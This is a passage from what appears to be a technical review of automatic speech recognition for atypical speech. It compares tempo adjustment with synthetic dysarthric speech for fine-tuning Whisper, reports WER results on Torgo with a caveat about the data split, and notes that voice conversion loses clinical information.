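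Adjusting the tempo of each syllable separately generally worked no better than changing the tempo uniformly, and it worked worse on single words. Errors in finding the syllables may explain this. Uniform compression imitates hurried speech poorly, but it adds few new faults when used as a repair.

The opposite approach makes typical speech sound atypical and trains on the result. The simplest version slows the speech down. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) applies a speed factor of 0.9 to recordings of speakers without the condition. In *DARS* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues built a speech synthesiser that predicts where a speaker with dysarthria would pause and then how long each sound would last.

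Fine-tuning a large Whisper model on this synthetic speech cut its WER on Torgo from 83.2% to 8.9%, the same as fine-tuning on real recordings. Adding sentences synthesised from LibriSpeech text lowered it to 7.8%. Wu and colleagues split the data by utterance, so the speakers in the test also appeared in the training data. Their figures therefore show how well the method adapts to known patients, and can't be compared with El Hajal and colleagues' 30% for new speakers.

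Converting a patient's speech to a narrator's voice and pace also removes information that other systems may need. The converted speech no longer shows how slowly the patient spoke, which a clinician may want to track, and it probably loses much of the emotion. An assistant that converts speech for its recogniser should pass the original recording to any model that judges the speaker's mood or health.
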